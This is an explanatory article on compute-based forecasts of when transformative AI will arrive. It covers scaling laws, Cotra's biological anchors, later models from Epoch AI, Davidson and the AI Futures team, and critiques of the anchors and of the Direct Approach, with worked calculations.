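# Common objections to compute-based AI timeline forecasts, and the forecasters' replies

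## How a compute-based forecast works

A compute-based forecast predicts when transformative AI will arrive. Its author estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and then the year in which a developer could afford that much. Transformative AI means AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, though some authors define it by economic growth instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in machine learning, published Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), which sets its main threshold at a gross world product 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak.

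The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra asked when a single development project might be able to obtain enough computation to train a transformative model, which is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. The summary also gives reasons for focusing on computation. Many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had faster hardware. Experiments show regular gains from training at larger scale. Computation also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

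### Compute, parameters and loss

Forecasters measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model, and forecasters usually compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

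Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb that ties these quantities together:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To make one prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six FLOP per parameter per token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this rule against a fuller count for six models and found that the two agreed to within about 10 per cent. They list GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.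 The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

Compute is an input. The usual measure of what it buys is loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token, so that lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's size, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this one:

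L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of it that no model can remove, because nobody can predict human text perfectly; it is 1.69 in the fit. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. A and B set how large these penalties are (406.4 and 410.7 in the fit), while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow (0.34 and 0.28). Because the exponents are small, ten times the parameters still leaves about 46 per cent of the parameter penalty, and ten times the data leaves about 52 per cent of the data penalty.

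The formula also shows how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training data. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to build Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a large range of tests. They concluded that size and data should grow in about equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go to a model ten times larger trained on ten times the text. If developers follow that advice, the loss can be predicted from compute, C, alone. Forecasters need a regularity like this to describe AI progress by a single quantity.

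### The chain from compute to a date

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), explained Cotra's method in terms of money. The method compares the cost of training a model larger than a human brain on the hardest tasks people do with the amount an AI developer could spend. Karnofsky put the training cost at roughly a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date is the year when the falling cost meets the developer's growing budget.

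A forecaster first estimates the compute requirement, which is the amount of training compute that transformative AI would need with the algorithms of a given year. Cotra used the algorithms of 2020 and based her estimates on brains, genomes and evolution. Many forecasters treat the requirement as a soft upper bound. That much compute would probably be enough, but less might do, because someone may find a method that uses less compute than training one enormous model.

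The supply side of the forecast is the compute available for the largest training run, which equals the dollars a developer will spend times the FLOP a dollar buys. In its 2023 interactive model, Epoch AI put the cost of that year's largest run at $61 million and the price of compute at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which gives about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both factors grow, but a forecaster has to decide where the growth stops, because spending that rises faster than the economy would eventually exceed it. Cotra capped spending on one training run at 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy. Epoch AI used a probability distribution for its cap, with 80 per cent of the probability between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent of gross world product. At its 2023 figure of $117 trillion for gross world product, that is about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for a single run.

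Forecasters also account for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. They do this by estimating effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. In an illustration from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would count as 10^27 in 2020 terms. The compute requirement has to use the same base year, or the forecaster counts the same improvements twice or not at all.

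The date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. Epoch AI's model states the condition as

A_t × I_t × F_t > T

where I_t is the investment in the largest training run in year t, F_t the FLOP per dollar, A_t the algorithmic gain and T the requirement. (This A has nothing to do with the A in the scaling law.) Nobody knows these values exactly, so the program draws each uncertain input at random from a range, runs the years forward and notes when the condition first holds. It repeats this many times. The share of runs in which the condition holds by 2050, say, is the model's probability of transformative AI by 2050.

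### A worked example

A simplified version of the calculation fits on one line. Suppose that the largest training run of 2020 used 10^23 FLOP, roughly the figure for GPT-3, and that transformative AI requires 10^35 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. The gap is twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose also that effective compute grows 3.6-fold every year. The time to close the gap is

12 / log10(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6 years

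which puts the date around 2041 or 2042.

The compute requirement lies within the range of medians, from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, that Cotra (2020) gave in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for models with about the computing power of a brain. It also matches Barnett's estimate that fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2022 algorithms. The growth rate is the 3.6-fold yearly increase that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

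At the example's 3.6-fold annual growth, a compute requirement ten times higher or lower moves the date by only 1.8 years. Barnett's uncertainty about the requirement had a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, which would move the date by five to six years either way. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year. Cotra expected a rapid scale-up until 2025 and slower growth afterwards. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected that in the slower period spending would double every two years, the price of compute would halve about every two and a half, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three, for a combined growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the gap in the example takes 30 years to close, until about 2050, compared with under 12 years, until about 2032, at the 10.7-fold rate that the Astral Codex Ten essay takes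 from Epoch AI's later data.

A constant growth rate is a simplification. In the full models, growth slows as spending nears its cap, and algorithmic progress also has a ceiling.

### The main models

Compute-based forecasting is older than deep learning. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computer speeds with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, each expected it in the late 2020s.

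Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to *train* a transformative model, whereas earlier forecasters had estimated how much it would take to run one. It also added algorithmic progress and spending as separate trends. Its median forecast for transformative AI was 2052.

In Davidson's takeoff model (2023), AI that can already do part of the work speeds up research on software and hardware, which makes effective compute grow faster. In Cotra's model, the growth trends continue regardless of what AI can do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value, and he simulated the period between those two points. Barnett reports that the model's default settings put full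 automation around 2040, or in 2053 with the effects of partial automation switched off.

The Direct Approach, by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (also 2023), bases the compute requirement on the scaling law instead of the brain. It estimates how much training a model would need before a human judge could no longer readily tell its long texts from an expert's. The rest of Epoch AI's interactive model extrapolates past trends much as Cotra did.

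Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues, calculates spending, so users no longer have to enter a trend for it. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of the whole economy, in which investment responds to the returns from automation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report that, with its median parameters, the model forecasts human-level AI in 2034.

Their own AI Futures Model (December 2025) changed the requirement again. They think that test results are now a better guide to the compute requirement than comparisons with the brain. They use time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They extend the trend until it reaches the level they think an AI would need to replace an entire coding staff.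 In most of their simulations, better software accounts for more of the progress than added training compute.

These models do not all forecast the same event, so two models' dates may differ by a few years for that reason alone. Cotra forecast when a transformative model would become affordable, and Davidson forecast when AI could do all cognitive work. The main timelines milestone in the AI Futures Model is the full automation of coding at an AI company.

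### A model's output and its author's view

A forecaster might not believe the date their own model produces, because they usually know of things that matter but aren't in the model, including the chance that the model is wrong.

Cotra's own median was 2050, close to her model's 2052. She chose the rounder date partly to avoid implying too much precision. She also thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay it, and underestimated the chance by late dates, because researchers would by then have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

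The gap was much wider at Epoch AI. Its interactive model has a median of 2029, though its makers warned readers not to take the output as their considered opinion. Barnett's own median, in May 2023, was 2045. Part of the difference arose because Epoch AI raised the model's growth rates that October, after he had written. Barnett also gave separate forecasts with and without major disruptions, which the model does not do. He expected transformative AI within 15 years if nothing large got in the way, such as a great-power war or substantial regulation. Once he allowed for such delays and for errors in the model, his median moved to about 20 years, with a long tail.

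Lifland and Kokotajlo, the two lead names on the AI Futures Model, responded in opposite ways when its output differed from their own judgment. With Lifland's parameters the model gave a median of late 2030, but he set his overall median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which it leaves out. Kokotajlo's intuition suggested earlier dates than the model did, and he lengthened his timelines because he decided his intuition was probably wrong. People who supply only the inputs can also disagree with a model's output. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that their overall timelines were longer than the dates the model produced from their predictions.

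Many disputes about these forecasts confuse the compute calculation with the forecaster's overall view of AI timelines. When the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized biological anchors, Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made, and at the link between her compute estimates and overall timelines. In another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found but still thought the method useful. However, someone who uses the method only to bound the date cannot also rely on its median. A prediction that regulation will delay AI by ten years challenges a forecaster's overall view without changing the calculation, whereas evidence that algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed changes the calculation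 itself.

### Where critics object

Some critics think that compute-based forecasts put transformative AI too early and others that they put it too late. They object at these points:

- **The requirement, when it comes from the brain.** Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, add that forecasters assume the step from brain-sized compute to human-level AI and have not demonstrated it.
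- **The requirement, when it comes from text prediction.** A lower loss may not bring the ability to do long and difficult work.
- **The reach of the scaling law.** Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and a forecast extends it to runs many orders of magnitude larger.
- **The move from training data to real work.** A model may do well on text like that in its training and badly on the tasks of an actual job.
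- **The supply of data.** More compute is of little use if developers run out of good text to train on.
- **The supply of compute.** Money, chips or electricity may run short before the requirement comes within reach.
- **Algorithmic progress as a multiplier.** Critics doubt that one number can stand for every improvement in method, and they disagree about how fast that number grows.
- **The assumption that present methods are enough.** Karnofsky notes that a far more efficient way to train AI would make the forecasts too late, and that they would be too early if human reasoning needs something that trial-and-error training cannot supply.
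- **The treatment of uncertainty.** Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to the biological estimates can move Cotra's date by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either her model or Davidson's.

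## Can the brain tell us how much compute is needed?

In 2020 Cotra estimated the compute requirement from the brain rather than from the progress of AI itself. She told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that nobody agreed on how to measure that progress. She had heard both that AI had automated only 0.1 per cent of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away, and that it had already solved vision, hearing, motor control and language, so researchers only had to put them together. People could at least try to estimate how much computation the brain does, and the brain proved that general intelligence is possible.

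### The brain's computing power

Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The blogger Scott Alexander summarizes the argument in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one FLOP, for a total of 10^15 FLOP per second. This estimate leaves out computation inside neurons. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the omission matters only if a neuron does over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Some people suspect that it does. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and thought most of them implausible.

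Cotra then adjusted the figure for how engineered things compare with evolved ones. An eye has a far higher resolution than a camera and takes less energy to make. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost much more to produce. Overall, she thought human designs tended to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. She reduced that gap by one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a person can. That left a model ten times the size of the brain, running at 10^16 FLOP per second.

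### The six anchors

Running such a model takes much less compute than training it, and Cotra had no direct way to calculate one amount from the other. She used six comparisons, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor treats childhood as the training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in total, only slightly more than GPT-3 used. Cotra doubted that this could be enough to train transformative AI, because AI models had always needed far more practice at a task than people do. She also argued that, at the 2020 rate of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much compute would have cost around $10 million, and somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if it were that cheap. After her adjustments, the median for this anchor was about 10^28 FLOP.

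A baby's brain is itself the product of evolution, so the evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. The sum is

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second each = 10^41 FLOP

The genome anchor falls in between. Evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains that grow from them. Cotra therefore imagined a model that does as much computation per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Researchers would have to find good values for those parameters, and each attempt would take years of simulated experience to judge. The median estimate of the compute required is about 10^33 FLOP. She gave this anchor little weight because nobody builds models this way, and the closest attempts had not worked well. Alexander pointed out that the Japanese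 canopy plant has a genome fifty times longer than ours, and that most human genes have nothing to do with intelligence.

The remaining three anchors carry most of the weight, and they take only the size of the model from biology. Cotra assumed that a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 10^15 parameters, and used the record of past training runs to estimate how many examples it would need. What she could not read off past runs was how long an example lasts. A language model guesses a word and finds out at once whether it was right. A model that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, may have to play for ten minutes before it knows whether it has won. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, meaning how long a model has to act before it learns whether it did well. In Alexander's simplified version,

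training compute ≈ H × 10^30 FLOP

where H is the horizon in seconds of the model's experience. (One such second is as much material as a person takes in in a second, or three to four words of text.) The formula implies about 10^14 examples. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to a thousand, her medium horizon from a thousand to a million (about twelve days), and her long horizon from a million to a billion (about 32 years). She expected horizons to lengthen as tasks became more realistic. Models trained on Atari games in 2015 in effect looked about seven seconds ahead, and by 2020 the models that played StarCraft and Dota looked ahead five to ten minutes.

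The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary and the weights from Alexander's review. (The summary has the weights of the short and long horizons the other way round.)

| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
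| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each has a wide distribution around it. Cotra took a weighted average of the distributions, which is appropriate if the anchors are rival hypotheses and at most one is true. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and nearly all the criticism she had received by 2021 was about them. Some people told her that the lifetime anchor would prove right, and others that AI would need at least as much compute as the evolution anchor implies.

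### Yudkowsky's case against the comparison

Yudkowsky objected to basing forecasts on the brain at all. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with a series of forecasters, from Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. In his view, the arrival date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available compute, but not the other two. He thinks the brain doesn't help with those, because it shows only how much computation evolution's design uses, and nobody is going to build that design.

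Yudkowsky compared forecasting from the brain's computation to forecasting from its energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI becomes possible once computers can draw 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. He thought that anyone who understood both would find their computation as hard to compare as their energy use, and that ignorance of both is no reason to expect the numbers to match. Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts space travel for the year when ships grow as large as the moon.

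Yudkowsky also had reasons to think that the brain's figure was too high. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to work massively in parallel, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can always imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general. The brain also uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than physics requires. This suggests that evolution had not come close to an optimal design, although we can't infer from the wasted energy how many of the brain's *operations* are unnecessary.

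Errors of this kind would more often overstate the compute needed than understate it. Yudkowsky recalled an estimate from around 2006 that evolution had performed about 10^43 operations. He thought at the time that this figure was absurdly high for AI, although he did not know which method would need less compute than evolution. Researchers rarely forget an efficient method once they have found it, so the compute needed to build a mind by the most efficient known method should only fall. Cotra allowed for this by including a term for algorithmic progress in her model. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would switch to a different method altogether, which is a separate dispute.

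His argument most weakens the lifetime and evolution anchors, which equate the total computation in a biological process with the total in a training run. The neural-network anchors take only one number from the brain and the rest from machine learning, but the compute requirement rises faster than that number does. If training data should grow in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, then a brain figure ten times higher means training a model ten times larger on ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the compute. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain therefore becomes a range of eight for training compute.

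There is little evidence on whether estimates of the brain's compute transfer to AI. Cotra compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power, and judged that DeepMind's StarCraft player was about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander asked what they were both supposed to be impressive at. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky puts a similar test to Moravec, whose reasoning implied that the supercomputers of the time should have matched a spider's vision and agility. Compute is a better basis for a forecast than watts in one respect, because AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. But that pattern comes only from artificial networks, so forecasters can use it to estimate how fast those networks improve, but not where a human brain would sit on the curve.

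### The dispute over the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor has also drawn criticism, partly because of what it counts. The 10^4 FLOP per second in Cotra's sum is her figure for a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. Nematodes are so numerous that, as Alexander notes, other animals barely affect the total. It is hard to see why the computation inside most of those worms should matter to how human intelligence emerged. Cotra concedes part of this point in her report. Natural populations are as large as their habitats allow, and she thought they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

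Other critics think the figure is too low, because evolution needed a world as well as brains. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected these objections. Nuño Sempere and Jennifer Lin each argued that anyone who wanted to rerun evolution would also have to simulate the environment in which the animals lived, competed and died. The size of the correction depends almost entirely on how detailed that environment has to be:

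- Sempere's own rough figures start at 5 × 10^27 FLOP and go up to at least 4 × 10^29, which would make no difference to a total of 10^41.
- Ege Erdil worked from the sunlight that has reached the Earth and the least energy that a computation can use in theory, and got 10^45.
- A simulation of the whole planet down to its molecules would take about 10^60.

Ahuja and Schmidt redid Erdil's calculation on the assumption that living things turn energy into computation no more efficiently than a human brain or body does. They got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's number. They also tried to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours. They thought even success would have undermined the anchor, because it would have replaced what evolution actually did with a guess about what might have been enough.

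Cotra's report does discuss the computation needed to run environments. Presenting text, images and code to a model takes almost none, and a video game takes roughly as much as the AI that plays it. She was less sure how much would be needed if a transformative model had to learn in a rich simulated world. Erdil added that we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so it may have evolved unusually fast on Earth. He thought that accounting for this could raise the compute estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn argued in the other direction that evolutionary search is so inefficient that the evolution anchor deserves a weight of 3 per cent.

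Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics often fail to distinguish the compute evolution used from the compute engineers would need to get the same result. The worms make the first figure a poor guide to the second. The estimate also leaves out the environment, so repeating what evolution did may take more than 10^41 FLOP. That figure is therefore an unreliable upper bound, but few forecasts depend on it because it is so far above the other anchors.

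### A bound instead of a best guess

Karnofsky argued that the method can show which dates for transformative AI would be surprising, though he conceded that it has serious limits. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build such AI through one giant run of blind trial and error. He agreed that compute was probably not the only obstacle, and that the method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He compared it unfavourably with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature.

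The reasoning is that a developer needs only one route that works. If there are several routes to transformative AI and they need C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on in compute, then the requirement is the smallest of them:

min(C₁, C₂, C₃, …) ≤ C₁

The compute needed for the brute-force route is an upper bound, because discovering a better method can only lower the requirement. Cotra wrote in her report, in a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that once the brute-force route is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken "that route or any cheaper route". This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because if AI systems turn out to use computation far more efficiently than the brain does, the bound still holds and the true date is earlier.

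But the brute-force route has to work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design would probably work if developers had decades to refine it, though he conceded that people could reasonably disagree. The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. According to Alexander's 2026 essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the scaling laws have mostly held and no new paradigm has displaced deep learning. However, this evidence does not quite test the GPT design alone, because developers have added other techniques to it, and nobody has yet trained a model with anything near 10^34 FLOP.

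The bound also assumes that a developer who can pay for the compute can take the route. The developer would also need suitable training data and tasks, and Karnofsky granted that 15 years might not be enough to assemble them. He thought 40 years probably would be, given how much money and talent was going into the field. This is one reason to call the bound soft, and it makes the bound more useful for distant dates than for near ones. A shortage of chips or electricity would also delay the date, without changing the amount of compute required.

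Even when all of this holds, a ceiling on the compute requirement gives no reason to think that AI is *not* coming soon. Karnofsky acknowledged in his reply to Yudkowsky that the method gives someone who expects AI early for reasons unrelated to biology no reason to change their mind. His own scepticism about early dates came from the number of uncertain things that would have to go right. Still, critics who attacked the method as a best guess had not simply misread it. Cotra called her median a rough central estimate rather than a pure upper bound. She thought the reasoning above made it too late, but she adjusted the other way for general caution. In an earlier essay, Karnofsky had called the method the best available "best guess estimate" for AI timelines, though less trustworthy than climate modelling.

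A bound that spans 22 orders of magnitude may seem too wide to be of any use. It is much narrower in years, because compute grows exponentially. At the 3.6-fold annual growth used earlier, 22 orders of magnitude take about 40 years to cross, and at 2.5-fold growth about 55. This is how Karnofsky could get from the anchors to dates:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability (2021) | Range he found reasonable |
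|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges conflict with the intuition, which Karnofsky thought most people had, that transformative AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. They would not settle an argument between two people who both expect it within a few decades, but Open Philanthropy's practical question was whether it could be ignored. Cotra said that the foundation's spending depended on whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of per cent, for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. However, the answer depends heavily on the growth rate, and the anchors cannot correct that rate if it is wrong.

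### Do the implausible anchors matter?

In his 2026 essay, Alexander reported that the strangest anchors make little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, which leaves the average close to the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. When he used only that anchor, the forecasting model's estimates barely changed. Cotra had run similar checks and found that the median hardly moved when she gave all six anchors equal weight or used only the three neural-network ones.

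The odd anchors matter little for the median, but they do affect the chance of transformative AI very soon. Cotra acknowledged in the interview that weighting the anchors equally changes the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years quite a lot, because the lifetime anchor then counts for more. Open Philanthropy cared most about those early years.

The reply to Alexander is that the cancellation should not reassure anybody. If an economist's forecast included wild scenarios at both ends, readers should ask how they got there and trust the middle of the forecast less as well. On this view, a procedure that gives a tenth of its weight to the nervous systems of worms is no longer connected to its subject, and the same procedure produced the more sensible-looking anchors. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2021, writing that doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different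 ways does not make it right.

This is a fair criticism of the decision to include the evolution anchor as a serious hypothesis, but it does not fully apply to the other anchors. The number of training examples in the neural-network anchors comes from experiments with real models, and the nematode estimate does not make those experiments less reliable. A better reason for doubt is that the anchors are not independent. Cotra called the brain's computing power the most important number in the model because it enters into every anchor in some way. An error in that number would shift all the anchors in the same direction, so averaging them would not remove it.

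### From brains to measurements

Later forecasters could drop the brain-based estimate and keep the rest of the method. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which Cotra released her report, praised the framework because a reader who disagrees with her about the compute requirement can enter a different distribution without changing anything else. Cotra had invited such changes and warned that many of her inputs were uncertain.

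By 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt thought the anchors had become less important, because forecasters could extrapolate from the growing abilities of AI systems. The AI Futures Model does this with METR's time horizons, which provide the agreed scale of progress that Cotra had found missing. In his 2026 essay Alexander also took METR's results as evidence about Cotra's anchors. AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and a growing share of tasks that take hours, but had not become transformative. He concluded that this ruled out Cotra's shortest horizon, and that a horizon of years was probably unnecessary because people can split most long projects into shorter ones.

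That inference conflates two quantities. Cotra's horizon is how long a model acts during training before it gets feedback on how well it did, while METR measures the length of the tasks that a trained model can complete. A model trained on very short examples might still complete long tasks, so success on tasks that take hours does not show that training needs examples of that length. If short examples are enough, the compute requirement is at the low end of Cotra's range.

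Even with measurements, forecasters have to judge where the threshold lies. Those who use time horizons must decide how long a task an AI has to complete before it changes the world, or at least speeds up AI research. According to Alexander, the AI Futures team guessed between a few weeks and a few months. Barnett and Besiroglu also had to choose a threshold for the Direct Approach, and they based it on how well a model imitates expert writing.

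## Does better text prediction mean greater ability?

A scaling law estimates how well a model will predict text, but a forecaster needs to know what the model will be able to do. The Direct Approach links the two through imitation. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be at least as good at that work. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 uses the same idea. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program probably plays at grandmaster level or better, because nearly all games end sooner.

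A program can be very good at Go without playing like a person, so competence does not require imitation. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the compute needed to imitate people as an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

### From loss to a number of tokens

A language model's loss is a cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p is the true probability distribution of the next token in human text, and q is the model's. The entropy, H(p), is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the extra loss from q differing from p. Barnett and Besiroglu identify the entropy with the constant E in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the divergence with the two penalty terms, A/N^α + B/D^β.

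The divergence also determines how quickly an ideal judge can tell the two sources apart. The judge knows both sets of probabilities, reads a text one token at a time, and updates the odds after each token according to how likely each source was to produce it. If a human wrote the text, the log odds of a human author rise by KL(p‖q) per token on average.

A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, or a log-odds of ln 9, about 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong and end at −2.2 instead, so the average at the stopping point is (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9, or about 1.76. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the expected length of text:

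tokens ≈ 0.8 ln 9 / KL(p‖q)

People are worse at this than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert's log-odds move in the same direction as the ideal judge's but more slowly, by a constant factor called the slowdown. A judge who notices only one piece of evidence in fifty has a slowdown of 50 and needs fifty times as much text to reach the same confidence.

The remaining choice is how long a text the model must sustain. For research, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest the length of a scientific paper. They asked Epoch AI's staff to estimate both the slowdown and the text length. The 15th and 85th percentiles of the estimates were about 10 and 289 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length.

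### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, its reducible loss, the part above E, is

406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 0.25 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. An ideal judge would need about 1.76 / 0.25, or 7 tokens, to recognize Chinchilla with 90 per cent confidence. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

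For the same human judge to need 10,000 tokens, roughly a paper's length, the ideal judge would have to need 200. The reducible loss would then be 1.76 / 200, or about 0.0088 nats, which is 28 times lower than Chinchilla's. If developers divide compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as

C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

so a tenfold reduction takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The 28-fold reduction takes more than nine, for a total of around 10^33 FLOP.

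This result depends heavily on the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version even worse. Their values for α and β are 0.35 and 0.37.

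| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 nats | 1.82 nats |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 nats | 0.16 nats |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 7 | 11 |
| Tokens a judge 50 times slower needs | 350 | 560 |
| Compute to sustain 10,000 tokens | about 10^33 FLOP | about 6 × 10^30 FLOP |

The refit cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 200. The research group Convergence Analysis reports a similar drop in *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024). When the group put the new constants into one version of Epoch AI's code, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

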